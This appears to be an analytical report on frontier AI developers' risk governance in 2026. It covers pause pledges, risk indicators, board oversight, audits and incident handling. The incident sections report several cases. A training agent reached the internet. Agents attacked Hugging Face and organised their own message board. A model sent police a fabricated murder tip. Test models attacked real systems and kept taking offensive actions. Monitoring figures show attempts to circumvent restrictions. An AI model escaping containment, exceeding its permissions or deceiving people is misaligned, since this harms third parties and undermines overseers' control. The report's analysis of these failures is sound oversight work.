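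Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, so Anthropic is not quite accurate when it describes its previous policy as applying regardless of what other developers did. The rewrite turned that exception into a general principle. This is an important change, but a smaller one than Anthropic's description implies.

The Future of Life Institute had seven AI researchers and governance experts review the companies' practices. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its decision and adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk.

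Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless said that developers should be able to slow down or stop, and the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. The Institute is unimpressed because each proposal would require well-funded companies in several countries to stop at the same time, on terms that others could verify. No company has offered to stop first. The proposals also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

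Anthropic has a reasonable case that a pause by one company might not make the world safer, but a weaker one for having no level of risk at which it would stop regardless of its competitors. Uncertain test results make a threshold harder to apply, but they are also a reason to leave a larger safety margin. OpenAI's decision in summer 2026 to pause some training for two weeks suggests that a developer can stop some work on its own, though such a short pause is little evidence of whether a company could sustain a long one.

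Anthropic deserves credit for explaining itself. Stelling and colleagues contrast its detailed public reasoning with changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made without clear justification. For example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments.

### Board approval

None of these frameworks shows that a company's board has approved a specific limit on risk. Anthropic provides the best evidence of board involvement. Its directors must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. So they presumably approved the change from keeping risks below an acceptable level to weighing them against benefits. But the policy sets no maximum level of risk, so the directors approved a way of making decisions without specifying how much risk the company may accept.

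Other companies describe who decides whether a particular model's risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, company leaders decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. Naver gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk management committee. Directors could use these powers without agreeing on a general limit on risk. Google DeepMind has published less detail. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, describes the new governance section as thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement.

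A board may have approved a risk appetite statement that the company keeps private. European officials may also know more than the public, because the EU Code requires companies to describe and justify their criteria for accepting risk.

Anthropic's rule on competitors could eventually produce clearer evidence of how much risk the company will accept. If the argument that its models add little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The directors would then have formally accepted a particular risk, although Anthropic could still describe that risk without numbers.

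## Do they track indicators with set limits?

Frontier developers measure many things, but they rarely publish a measurement together with a limit and a fixed response to crossing it. OpenAI comes closest for dangerous abilities, because it chooses in advance the test score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Published limits for safeguards are even rarer. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released several new figures on how fast OpenAI can stop a model and how much research the companies' models do, but most consist of one or two readings with no stated limit.

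### Capability thresholds as risk indicators

A capability threshold can work as a key risk indicator (KRI) if it has a measurable number, a schedule for measuring it, a limit, and an action that follows when the number reaches the limit. The invented indicator for SEC-07 has all four, because it is a weekly count of contractor accounts that triggers a freeze on new access when it reaches 25.

Most published thresholds do not include a number. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve frameworks at 10% or below for quantitative KRI thresholds. A common phrase is "meaningful uplift", meaning the extra help a model gives someone trying to do harm, but most companies do not specify how much help is meaningful. Two testers could therefore agree that a model saves a bomb-maker three weeks but disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

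Frameworks score somewhat higher for describing thresholds in words. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each score 50% because they have several levels that trigger different responses, and a lower level works like an amber warning zone. Google DeepMind scores 25% because it has only one critical level for most dangers.

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is unusually precise. A model reaches the Critical level if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. It must also keep up that pace for several months. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development.

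This signal would come very late. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the limit would be four weeks. If OpenAI then waited three months to confirm that the faster pace had lasted, it would have built about three new generations before it acted. OpenAI also has to judge what counts as a generation, since the step from o1 to o3 is only an example.

OpenAI's test scores can give an earlier warning. GPT-6 Astra was tested on fixing bugs from OpenAI's research, and it scored below the threshold for a closer look at whether its self-improvement ability was High. A score with a threshold like this is close to an ordinary key risk indicator. The main difference is that OpenAI runs the test when it prepares to release a model, and often changes the test, so outsiders seldom get a long series of scores.

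The danger from a model also depends on events outside the company. A terrorist group might recruit a biologist, or it might become cheaper to draw dangerous abilities out of an existing model. Few developers track such changes, and nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less for doing so. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, for considering information that does not come from testing a particular model, including its own progress in speeding up AI research. Meta scores 25% for recognising that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse over time.

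Even a good indicator is of little use without a firm response. Stelling and colleagues scored developers on their commitment to halt development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, and most of the others scored 25% or less. OpenAI's commitment does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. The scored version of Anthropic's policy mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but Anthropic has since replaced that version, including its promise to pause.

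### Testing schedules

In the same study, Anthropic was the only company to define its testing frequency by both a fixed period and an increase in the computing power used for training, and it scored 100% on this point. A large increase in computing power can produce a sudden jump in ability, and testing at fixed intervals also catches the gradual gains that come from using the same model better.

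| Company | Published schedule |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | After a fixed period or a set increase in training computation |
| Naver | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold |
| Microsoft | At least every six months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools |
| G42 | Internal reports on capability tests at least every six months |

Microsoft's rule reflects the fact that a model can become more dangerous after release, because users may find better ways to prompt it or connect it to software that lets it carry out longer tasks. Seven of the twelve companies score 10% or less for the frequency of their tests, so outsiders cannot tell when most developers would notice such a change.

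Whether six months is often enough depends on how fast models improve. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a dangerous ability grew at that rate, it would rise by almost 80% between quarterly tests (2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8) and more than triple between half-yearly ones (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). To ensure that a model couldn't pass from green to red between two tests, a company that tested twice a year would have to set its amber level at less than a third of its red level.

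At that pace, Naver's sixfold trigger would rarely prompt an extra test. Performance would take about nine months to rise sixfold, and by then Naver would have tested three times under its quarterly rule. The trigger is still useful if performance jumps suddenly, for example with a new generation of models.

Frequent tests can also give falsely low readings if the testers are less skilled than real attackers. OpenAI scores 90% for describing how it tries to get the best performance out of a model, and Anthropic and Microsoft score 75%. Five companies score zero because their frameworks do not recognise that testers should match the methods of likely attackers.

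### Numbers that developers removed

Some developers have made their thresholds less precise. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave "2x" as an example of how much AI would have to accelerate AI progress to reach one of its thresholds. Outsiders could at least tell from this that the company had in mind something like a doubling, not a 10% improvement. Version 3.0 left out the figure.

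xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 removed them. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, scored above the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. That does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them. The tests might have been too easy, for example, in which case replacing them would have been sensible. But xAI did not replace them with new numbers, and it gave no clear justification that would let outsiders rule out the less flattering explanation.

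Both companies have revised their frameworks since then, so either may have changed its thresholds again. Anthropic provides a clearer example of a number in use in 2026. It judges AI's effect on its own research partly by whether the pace of progress has doubled. According to Benzinga's summary of the August Risk Report, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

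Nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI, so Anthropic has to use other measurements, such as how much more productive its staff are, to estimate whether progress has doubled in speed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, disputes how the company does this. Anthropic observed a fourfold gain in productivity and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, which puts the limit at about 40-fold. Redwood thinks that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough, although it doubts that a fourfold gain in productivity means the work goes four times as fast.

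The same reading of 4 would therefore be a tenth of the way to the limit by Anthropic's estimate (4 ÷ 40) and four fifths by Redwood's (4 ÷ 5). In risk management terms, the indicator would be green by Anthropic's estimate and amber by Redwood's. This disagreement matters more than the precision of the reading, so a company that uses such an indicator should publish the conversion as well as the result.

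### Limits for safeguards

Stelling and colleagues also looked for the minimum levels that key control indicators (KCIs) require, in three kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Best standard in words | Standard in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of a model | G42, 90% | Google DeepMind scores 50%; ten companies score zero |
| Protection against misuse | OpenAI, 75% | No company scores above 10% |
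| Evidence that a model will not escape control | OpenAI, 50% | Not scored separately; eight companies score zero for any standard |

Under G42's standard for its most sensitive models, even a state-backed group should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Google DeepMind gets credit for numbers because it refers to RAND's security levels, which rank protection by the kind of attacker it can withstand. These levels are useful, but they describe what the security is designed to do, while the invented KCI for SEC-07 would show whether it worked by measuring the share of simulated thefts that the security team stops.

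For misuse, OpenAI names three aims: resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), detecting harmful activity, and limiting some abilities to trusted users. It sets no minimum for any of them. Stelling and colleagues suggest limits such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% or a refusal rate above 99%.

Those limits would be a clear improvement, but a maximum jailbreak rate is meaningful only alongside a measure of how quickly the company stops repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company detects the attempts and closes the account after five, the chance falls to about 5%. An attacker can open several accounts, so the real figure would be higher.

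Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to requiring key control indicators for one level of its safeguards. Before releasing a model that needed those safeguards, the company had to specify what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and how it would review performance at reasonable intervals. An internal team could have turned this into precise limits, but the policy gave no figures.

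Developers now publish more results than their frameworks suggest. Astra's system card, for example, gives the model's refusal rate on prompts meant to trick it, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum for that rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes results from monitoring the model's behaviour. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%.

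Even rates this low can add up to many incidents, because a busy model produces an enormous number of responses. At a rate just under 0.01%, 10 million responses would include almost 1,000 attempts to get around restrictions. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attempts could lead to and how many of them other safeguards would stop. A company that set a limit in advance would have to answer those questions without knowing the result.

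OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, contains perhaps the closest thing to a numerical KCI. It describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system connects to every research workload in which a model produces output, including those used for training and testing, and the models stop if the system itself fails. Outsiders therefore have a specific claim to test. OpenAI could turn the figure into a full KCI by running regular drills, publishing the share that finish within 35 seconds and promising to suspend some work if too many fail.

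### Company figures on AI-led research

Developers have also started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. These figures are relevant to two of the risks in Anthropic's Risk Reports, sabotage and automated research, because people may find it harder to check the work as models do more of it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as running an experiment. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three measures from inside the company. The first could serve as a KRI and the second as a KCI.

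*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the best-known result in September. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The table lists this estimate with other figures that could serve as indicators.

| Measure | Published readings | Series or limit |
|---|---|---|
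| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Two readings, no stated limit |
| How often Claude matches a human's judgement about the next step in research | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Two readings, no stated limit |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays for each human workday | 3.1 in September 2026 | One reading, no stated limit |
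| Time OpenAI takes to halt a research workload after deciding to | Within 35 seconds, November 2026 | One figure, which could serve as a limit |
| Astra's success in fixing bugs from OpenAI's research | 78% in September 2026 | One model's result, with a score chosen in advance |

The figures for Claude's judgement come from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays.

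Only the last measure in the table has both a reading and a limit that triggers a decision. For the others, outsiders can't tell what value would make the company change course. Anthropic could, for example, require an outside reviewer to check its monitoring before Claude leads more than half of the research. Without a rule like that, the 26% figure is informative about the company but does not work as a KRI.

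The two readings for AI-led work also show why an indicator should be measured at regular intervals. Claude's share rose by at least 25 percentage points between February and August. If Anthropic had set an amber level of 10%, the share would have passed it in that period, but the published figures do not show when. Monthly readings would have shown whether the share rose steadily or jumped when a new model arrived.

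Another reason for caution is that Anthropic measures the share using ratings by its own models, so a new rating model could change the figure even if staff worked exactly as before. OpenAI's ratio is hard to interpret because three days of agents' work for each day of human work might represent a lot of useful research, or many failed attempts that a person would not have made.

Outside evaluators could help with both problems. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk assessors'. They would monitor these measures, verify safety practices and report incidents. METR has already published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

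An indicator can also stop being useful when models exceed the range it can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview could complete tasks lasting at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR could measure without new tasks. METR then built harder tasks, and by November it had measured public models at up to 27 hours. Those results form a far longer series than either company has published about its own research. If METR had kept the old tasks, the results would have levelled off and looked reassuring on a dashboard, even though the models were still improving.

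### How quickly developers detected incidents in 2026

Incidents in 2026 tested safeguards under real conditions. They suggest it is worth measuring separately how long a company takes to detect a problem, to stop it and to tell the people affected.

OpenAI has given unusually exact times for one case. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the public internet when it should not have been able to. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the company's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got online. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and someone had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

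OpenAI detected the problem quickly but responded slowly, and the whole episode lasted about 2 hours and 42 minutes. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to stop the run, and Control Room had worked as OpenAI now describes, the episode would have ended in under 16 minutes. But the 35-second limit applies only once someone decides to intervene, so a company could meet it every time and still take hours to respond. A better KCI would measure the time from the alert, or from the event itself.

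After the incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. METR's October review found that OpenAI's internal monitoring had incomplete coverage.

OpenAI had a different problem in two earlier cases, when tests before wider use did not prepare it for what happened. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. They appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of judging each step alone. It then restored limited access.

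The other was the Hugging Face incident, also in July. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says researchers later discovered that the agents had built their own message board. A count of successful intrusions would not have shown this, although agents organising among themselves could be an important warning sign.

OpenAI responded by pausing the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload before allowing it to resume, and some needed further changes first. OpenAI says the stricter security requirements came at great cost and delayed its research, which is good evidence that it took the incident seriously. The pause would be better evidence of risk management if OpenAI had specified beforehand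 what kind of incident would trigger it.

Anthropic took much longer to deal with a less technical incident. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the company asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Police said the tip went to spam and nobody passed it on for investigation, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

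Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip in October, in a report on several unintended actions by its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

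That condition is close to a KCI with an action attached, because a safeguard must reach a standard before the activity can restart. But the condition sets no number for "reliably". If Anthropic planted 100 harmless versions of such behaviour in its tests and its monitors caught 90, one manager might consider that reliable and another might not. Police described the two months as a delay in both detecting and reporting the tip. Delays in detection and reporting need different remedies, because better monitoring would not help a company that already knew about an incident but was slow to report it.

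Anthropic found more serious incidents by searching old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the search found four cases in which models taking cybersecurity tests reached the open internet and acted against real systems. All four took place in misconfigured tests built by the same outside partner, and at least some of the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

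Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. An indicator based on that rate would almost certainly have stayed within its limit, although a single case could have done serious damage. Anthropic considered the behaviour misaligned but limited, since the models kept to the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide evidence. It also had reason not to blame the faulty set-up alone, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

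The company then built a real-time classifier, an automated check for models that probe a test environment aggressively, try to escape from it or unexpectedly gain internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier recognises the behaviour, the company no longer has a long wait for someone to search the records.

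In a further search of recent tests, Anthropic found various configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Those near misses would make a good key risk indicator. Beasley and colleagues recommend working backwards from a risk event to its causes. For an attack on a real company, one cause is a wrongly configured test, which staff can find and fix before any model runs in it. Anthropic could count the mistakes each month, set a limit at which it stops running new tests, and publish both the count and the limit.

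## Who owns the risks, and who checks the work?

Most frontier developers describe how they decide whether to release a model, but few name an owner for each risk or promise independent checks on their safeguards. Anthropic has an executive in charge of its safety policy and a trust that can request outside reviews. OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee, although its leaders may make decisions without the advisory group. Google DeepMind once named three councils in its framework, then replaced them with an unspecified "governance function".

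### Why the tools depend on people

A risk listed in the register without an owner can stay above its ceiling for months because nobody is responsible for reducing it. A board normally approves the risk appetite because managers who set their own could change it whenever it became inconvenient. Someone must also be obliged to act on each indicator. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours.

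Many companies separate the managers who own risks from the specialists who challenge their assessments and the internal auditors who check both groups. In SEC-07, the invented entry about stolen model weights, the head of security owns the risk and scores its likelihood at 2. A chief risk officer could ask why the score isn't 3. An internal auditor could test whether contractors lose their access when their work ends. If the head of security did all three jobs, probably nobody else would catch a mistake in the score.

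### How common these roles are

Stelling and colleagues looked for these roles in the twelve published frameworks. In their commentary, they give the number of companies that scored zero for internal audit as both seven and nine. The table uses their full results, which show seven.

| Role or body | Median score | Companies at 0% | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | 10% | 4 | Microsoft and xAI, 75% |
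| Executive risk officer | 0% | 8 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 9 | G42, 90% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 9 | Nvidia, 50% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 7 | Microsoft, 75% |
| External audit | 10% | 1 | G42, 90% |
| Board risk committee | 0% | 7 | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |

The commentary and the full results also disagree on xAI's score for risk owners, which is 25% in one and 75% in the other, so small differences between companies mean little. The zeros are more informative, although Amazon, for example, could have a corporate risk department that is not mentioned in its framework. Such a department would help only if it covered dangerous AI capabilities as well as financial and legal risks.

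A framework that combined the best governance practices from all twelve companies would score about 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This is the widest gap among the four areas Stelling and colleagues assessed. They suggest that developers may still have to invent ways to measure AI risk, whereas banks and nuclear companies have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. A developer could appoint a risk officer without new research.

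None of the twelve frameworks describes a full equivalent of a bank's chief risk officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest. G42 and Cohere each score 25% for partial equivalents. G42 has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and Cohere's chief executive has delegated authority over risk to the Chief Scientist.

Some frameworks with low overall scores contain useful details. Magic's board, with advice from outside experts, must approve changes to the tests the company uses as risk indicators. This makes it harder for managers to replace a test just before a model crosses its limit. Nvidia commits to regular safety drills, which can reveal whether the people responsible for handling an emergency know what to do.

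At Amazon, a test result above a critical threshold goes to the senior vice president for the model's development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president probably has the strongest reason to want the model released, so it helps that two people from other departments receive it too.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant decisions to train or release models, oversaw the policy's implementation and made sure it had enough resources. Under version 3.4, the officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report.

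These duties make the officer important but not clearly independent. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make risk decisions or challenge them. They think an executive risk officer should make sure the process works without owning the risks. An officer who has approved a model's release has a stake in that decision and may find it harder to admit later that the safeguards were too weak.

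Version 2.2 partly addressed this problem. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. It also committed to outside reviews of its compliance about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A procedural review can miss a serious failure. The reviewer might confirm that both executives signed the right document on time without discovering that a safeguard was off. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, which correct paperwork would not have prevented.

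### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside reviews

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the only clear example in the twelve frameworks of an oversight body outside the board. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic shared its decision, the supporting report and any feedback with the Trust before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards. The Trust could object, but the policy did not give it a veto.

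On 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy authorised the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The company can therefore no longer choose a lenient reviewer without the Trust's agreement. The new version also formally required regular briefings to the Trust.

Anthropic's version 3.4 has a section on external review, which sets rules for how reviewers are selected, when they work, what they may see and what their reviews must contain. At least one outside review is public, METR's assessment of the February chapter on automated research. METR examined whether the evidence supported Anthropic's rating, not just whether Anthropic had followed procedure.

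METR's review covers only one of the four risks in the February report. A review of the chapters on chemical and biological weapons would need different expertise. In its analysis of version 3.0, GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports for increasing transparency but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. METR's review reduces that reliance for automated research.

Outside reviewers also need freedom to publish what they find. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's scores predate its current rules on external review, and METR was evidently able to publish criticism. A written promise would still be valuable because a company has the most reason to interfere when a review could delay a major release.

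### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI scores 90% for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the panel that advises its leaders on releases, but only 50% for having people who can challenge management. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI's leaders to make decisions "without the SAG's participation".

Leaders may need to shut down a dangerous model within minutes, and an advisory group should not be able to block a decision by failing to meet. These are reasonable grounds for letting leaders act alone, but they do not require a general power that also covers releasing a model. OpenAI could let its leaders stop work immediately but require them to wait for the group's advice before a release, and to explain their reasons to the board if they go against it.

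In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the group. This would give the group a veto instead of only an advisory role. Its independence would then matter more, because its members are company leaders who may face the same commercial pressures as the executives they advise.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee provides a further check. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its four leaders included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so the committee was initially supposed to oversee decisions by one of its own members.

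The role of the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee has since grown. Under the Preparedness Framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the committee can review decisions by OpenAI's leaders and require reports from them, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI therefore has a stronger check at board level than within management.

The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC.

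凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a contributor's post on a Chinese news site, says that the committee has the final decision on releasing new models, including Astra. The framework gives that decision to OpenAI's leaders, and the board can reverse it. Both descriptions could be true if the committee approves major releases in practice, but the framework is better evidence of the committee's formal powers.

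A power to reverse a decision works only if directors learn about the decision in time and choose to act. If they don't act, a major release continues, whereas a rule requiring the committee's approval would block the release until the committee approved it.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would join the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI aligned with human interests. He had also been a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

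Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can take part in the committee's oversight of the company, but he votes only on the nonprofit's board.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member with the technical knowledge to question the company's evidence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

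Neither the statement nor OpenAI's framework quantifies an acceptable level of risk, so the committee has no published limit to judge a release against.

Christiano said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He wants people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment shows that OpenAI has added expertise to its oversight, but not how much influence he has. A published account of a release that the committee delayed or changed would be much stronger evidence.

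### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI also needs staff to do the work that its leaders and directors review. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before the team was disbanded.

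OpenAI denied it on 18 August. A spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, that the team still existed and that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial.

Both accounts describe separate senior staff with responsibility for particular risks, but they differ on whether those people still form one team. OpenAI did continue its assessment work, since it confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September.

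Each of the three categories OpenAI rates has a leader, so there is someone to ask when a safeguard fails. In that respect, the arrangement OpenAI describes is closer to standard risk management than a single team would be. Stelling and colleagues had given OpenAI only 10% for naming risk owners in its 2025 framework. But a risk owner needs the authority to delay a model, and a research leader may lack that authority despite knowing a great deal about the danger.

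Separate leaders can also miss risks that cross their boundaries. The Hugging Face attack involved cyber abilities, but it was also a failure to contain agents during a test. If the cyber leader watched the abilities and another team managed the test environment, each might have assumed the other was responsible for the connection between the two. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. In OpenAI's account, Jain could provide it if she receives information from every team involved.

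Her independence is a separate question. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety while OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president. The merger may help safety staff find problems earlier, since they work more closely with the people training the models. But it also appears to make one executive responsible for both research progress and the people who might need to slow it down.

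### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's framework gives the clearest description of who owns risks. It delegates authority for managing them to designated senior executives. Stelling and colleagues think a framework should ideally go further and name an owner for each risk, as a register does.

Microsoft also places the framework under its existing corporate governance, "including independent internal audit". Extending an existing audit department may be easier than building a new one. The wording does not specify what the auditors examine. They might test whether safeguards prevent misuse, or only check that staff completed the required assessments. Microsoft scores 10% for involving external auditors.

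G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has the most formal arrangements within management. Its Frontier AI Governance Board is a management committee, not a board of directors, and consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. The committee and executive leadership receive G42's half-yearly reports on model tests.

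G42 also commits to annual external audits of its compliance with the framework and to independent internal audits. These are firmer commitments than most developers make. But like Anthropic's procedural reviews, compliance audits can show that staff followed a procedure without showing that it works. In SEC-07, auditors could confirm that someone counted contractor accounts every week, but they would need to simulate a theft to find out whether an intruder could still copy the weights.

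Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. This is a reason to be careful about G42's high scores, because an organisation that helps write a document is likely to include the practices it later looks for. SaferAI's involvement does not make the governance board or the audit commitments less real. It also did not guarantee high marks throughout, since G42 scores zero for risk owners.

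### Google DeepMind's unnamed governance function

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three bodies that could be involved in its decisions: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0, in September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for advice and challenge as a result.

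The councils may have continued as before, and a general phrase means the company doesn't have to revise its framework whenever it reorganises. But when the framework named the councils, an outsider could ask whether a particular one had reviewed a model, and could notice if it disappeared. Under the newer wording, any group that Google DeepMind considers appropriate could satisfy the framework. The old version was also unclear about which council had to approve what, partly because it joined their names with "and/or".

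Even after version 3.1, the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executive leadership. It recommended that the company establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

### Whether staff can raise concerns

Formal checks depend on employees reporting what they know. The contractors in SEC-07 might notice long before an auditor does that old accounts still work. Anthropic and G42 score 90% for their commitments on speaking up, Microsoft and xAI score 75%, and the other eight companies score 10% or less.

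In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft offers anonymity and protection from retaliation through its existing reporting channels. OpenAI's framework includes a policy for raising concerns, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment against retaliation in it.

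OpenAI's handling of dissent became a public dispute in October 2026, after the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. They also said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to speak up, a claim OpenAI responded to in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

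A company can have legitimate reasons to dismiss someone who has criticised it, so the firings alone do not establish retaliation. But colleagues may become more cautious even if the dismissals were justified, especially if they cannot see the evidence. An independent investigation that reported to the Safety and Security Committee could help settle whether the dismissals were fair.

The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute recommended that Meta strengthen whistleblower protections and set up a way to audit its safety framework.

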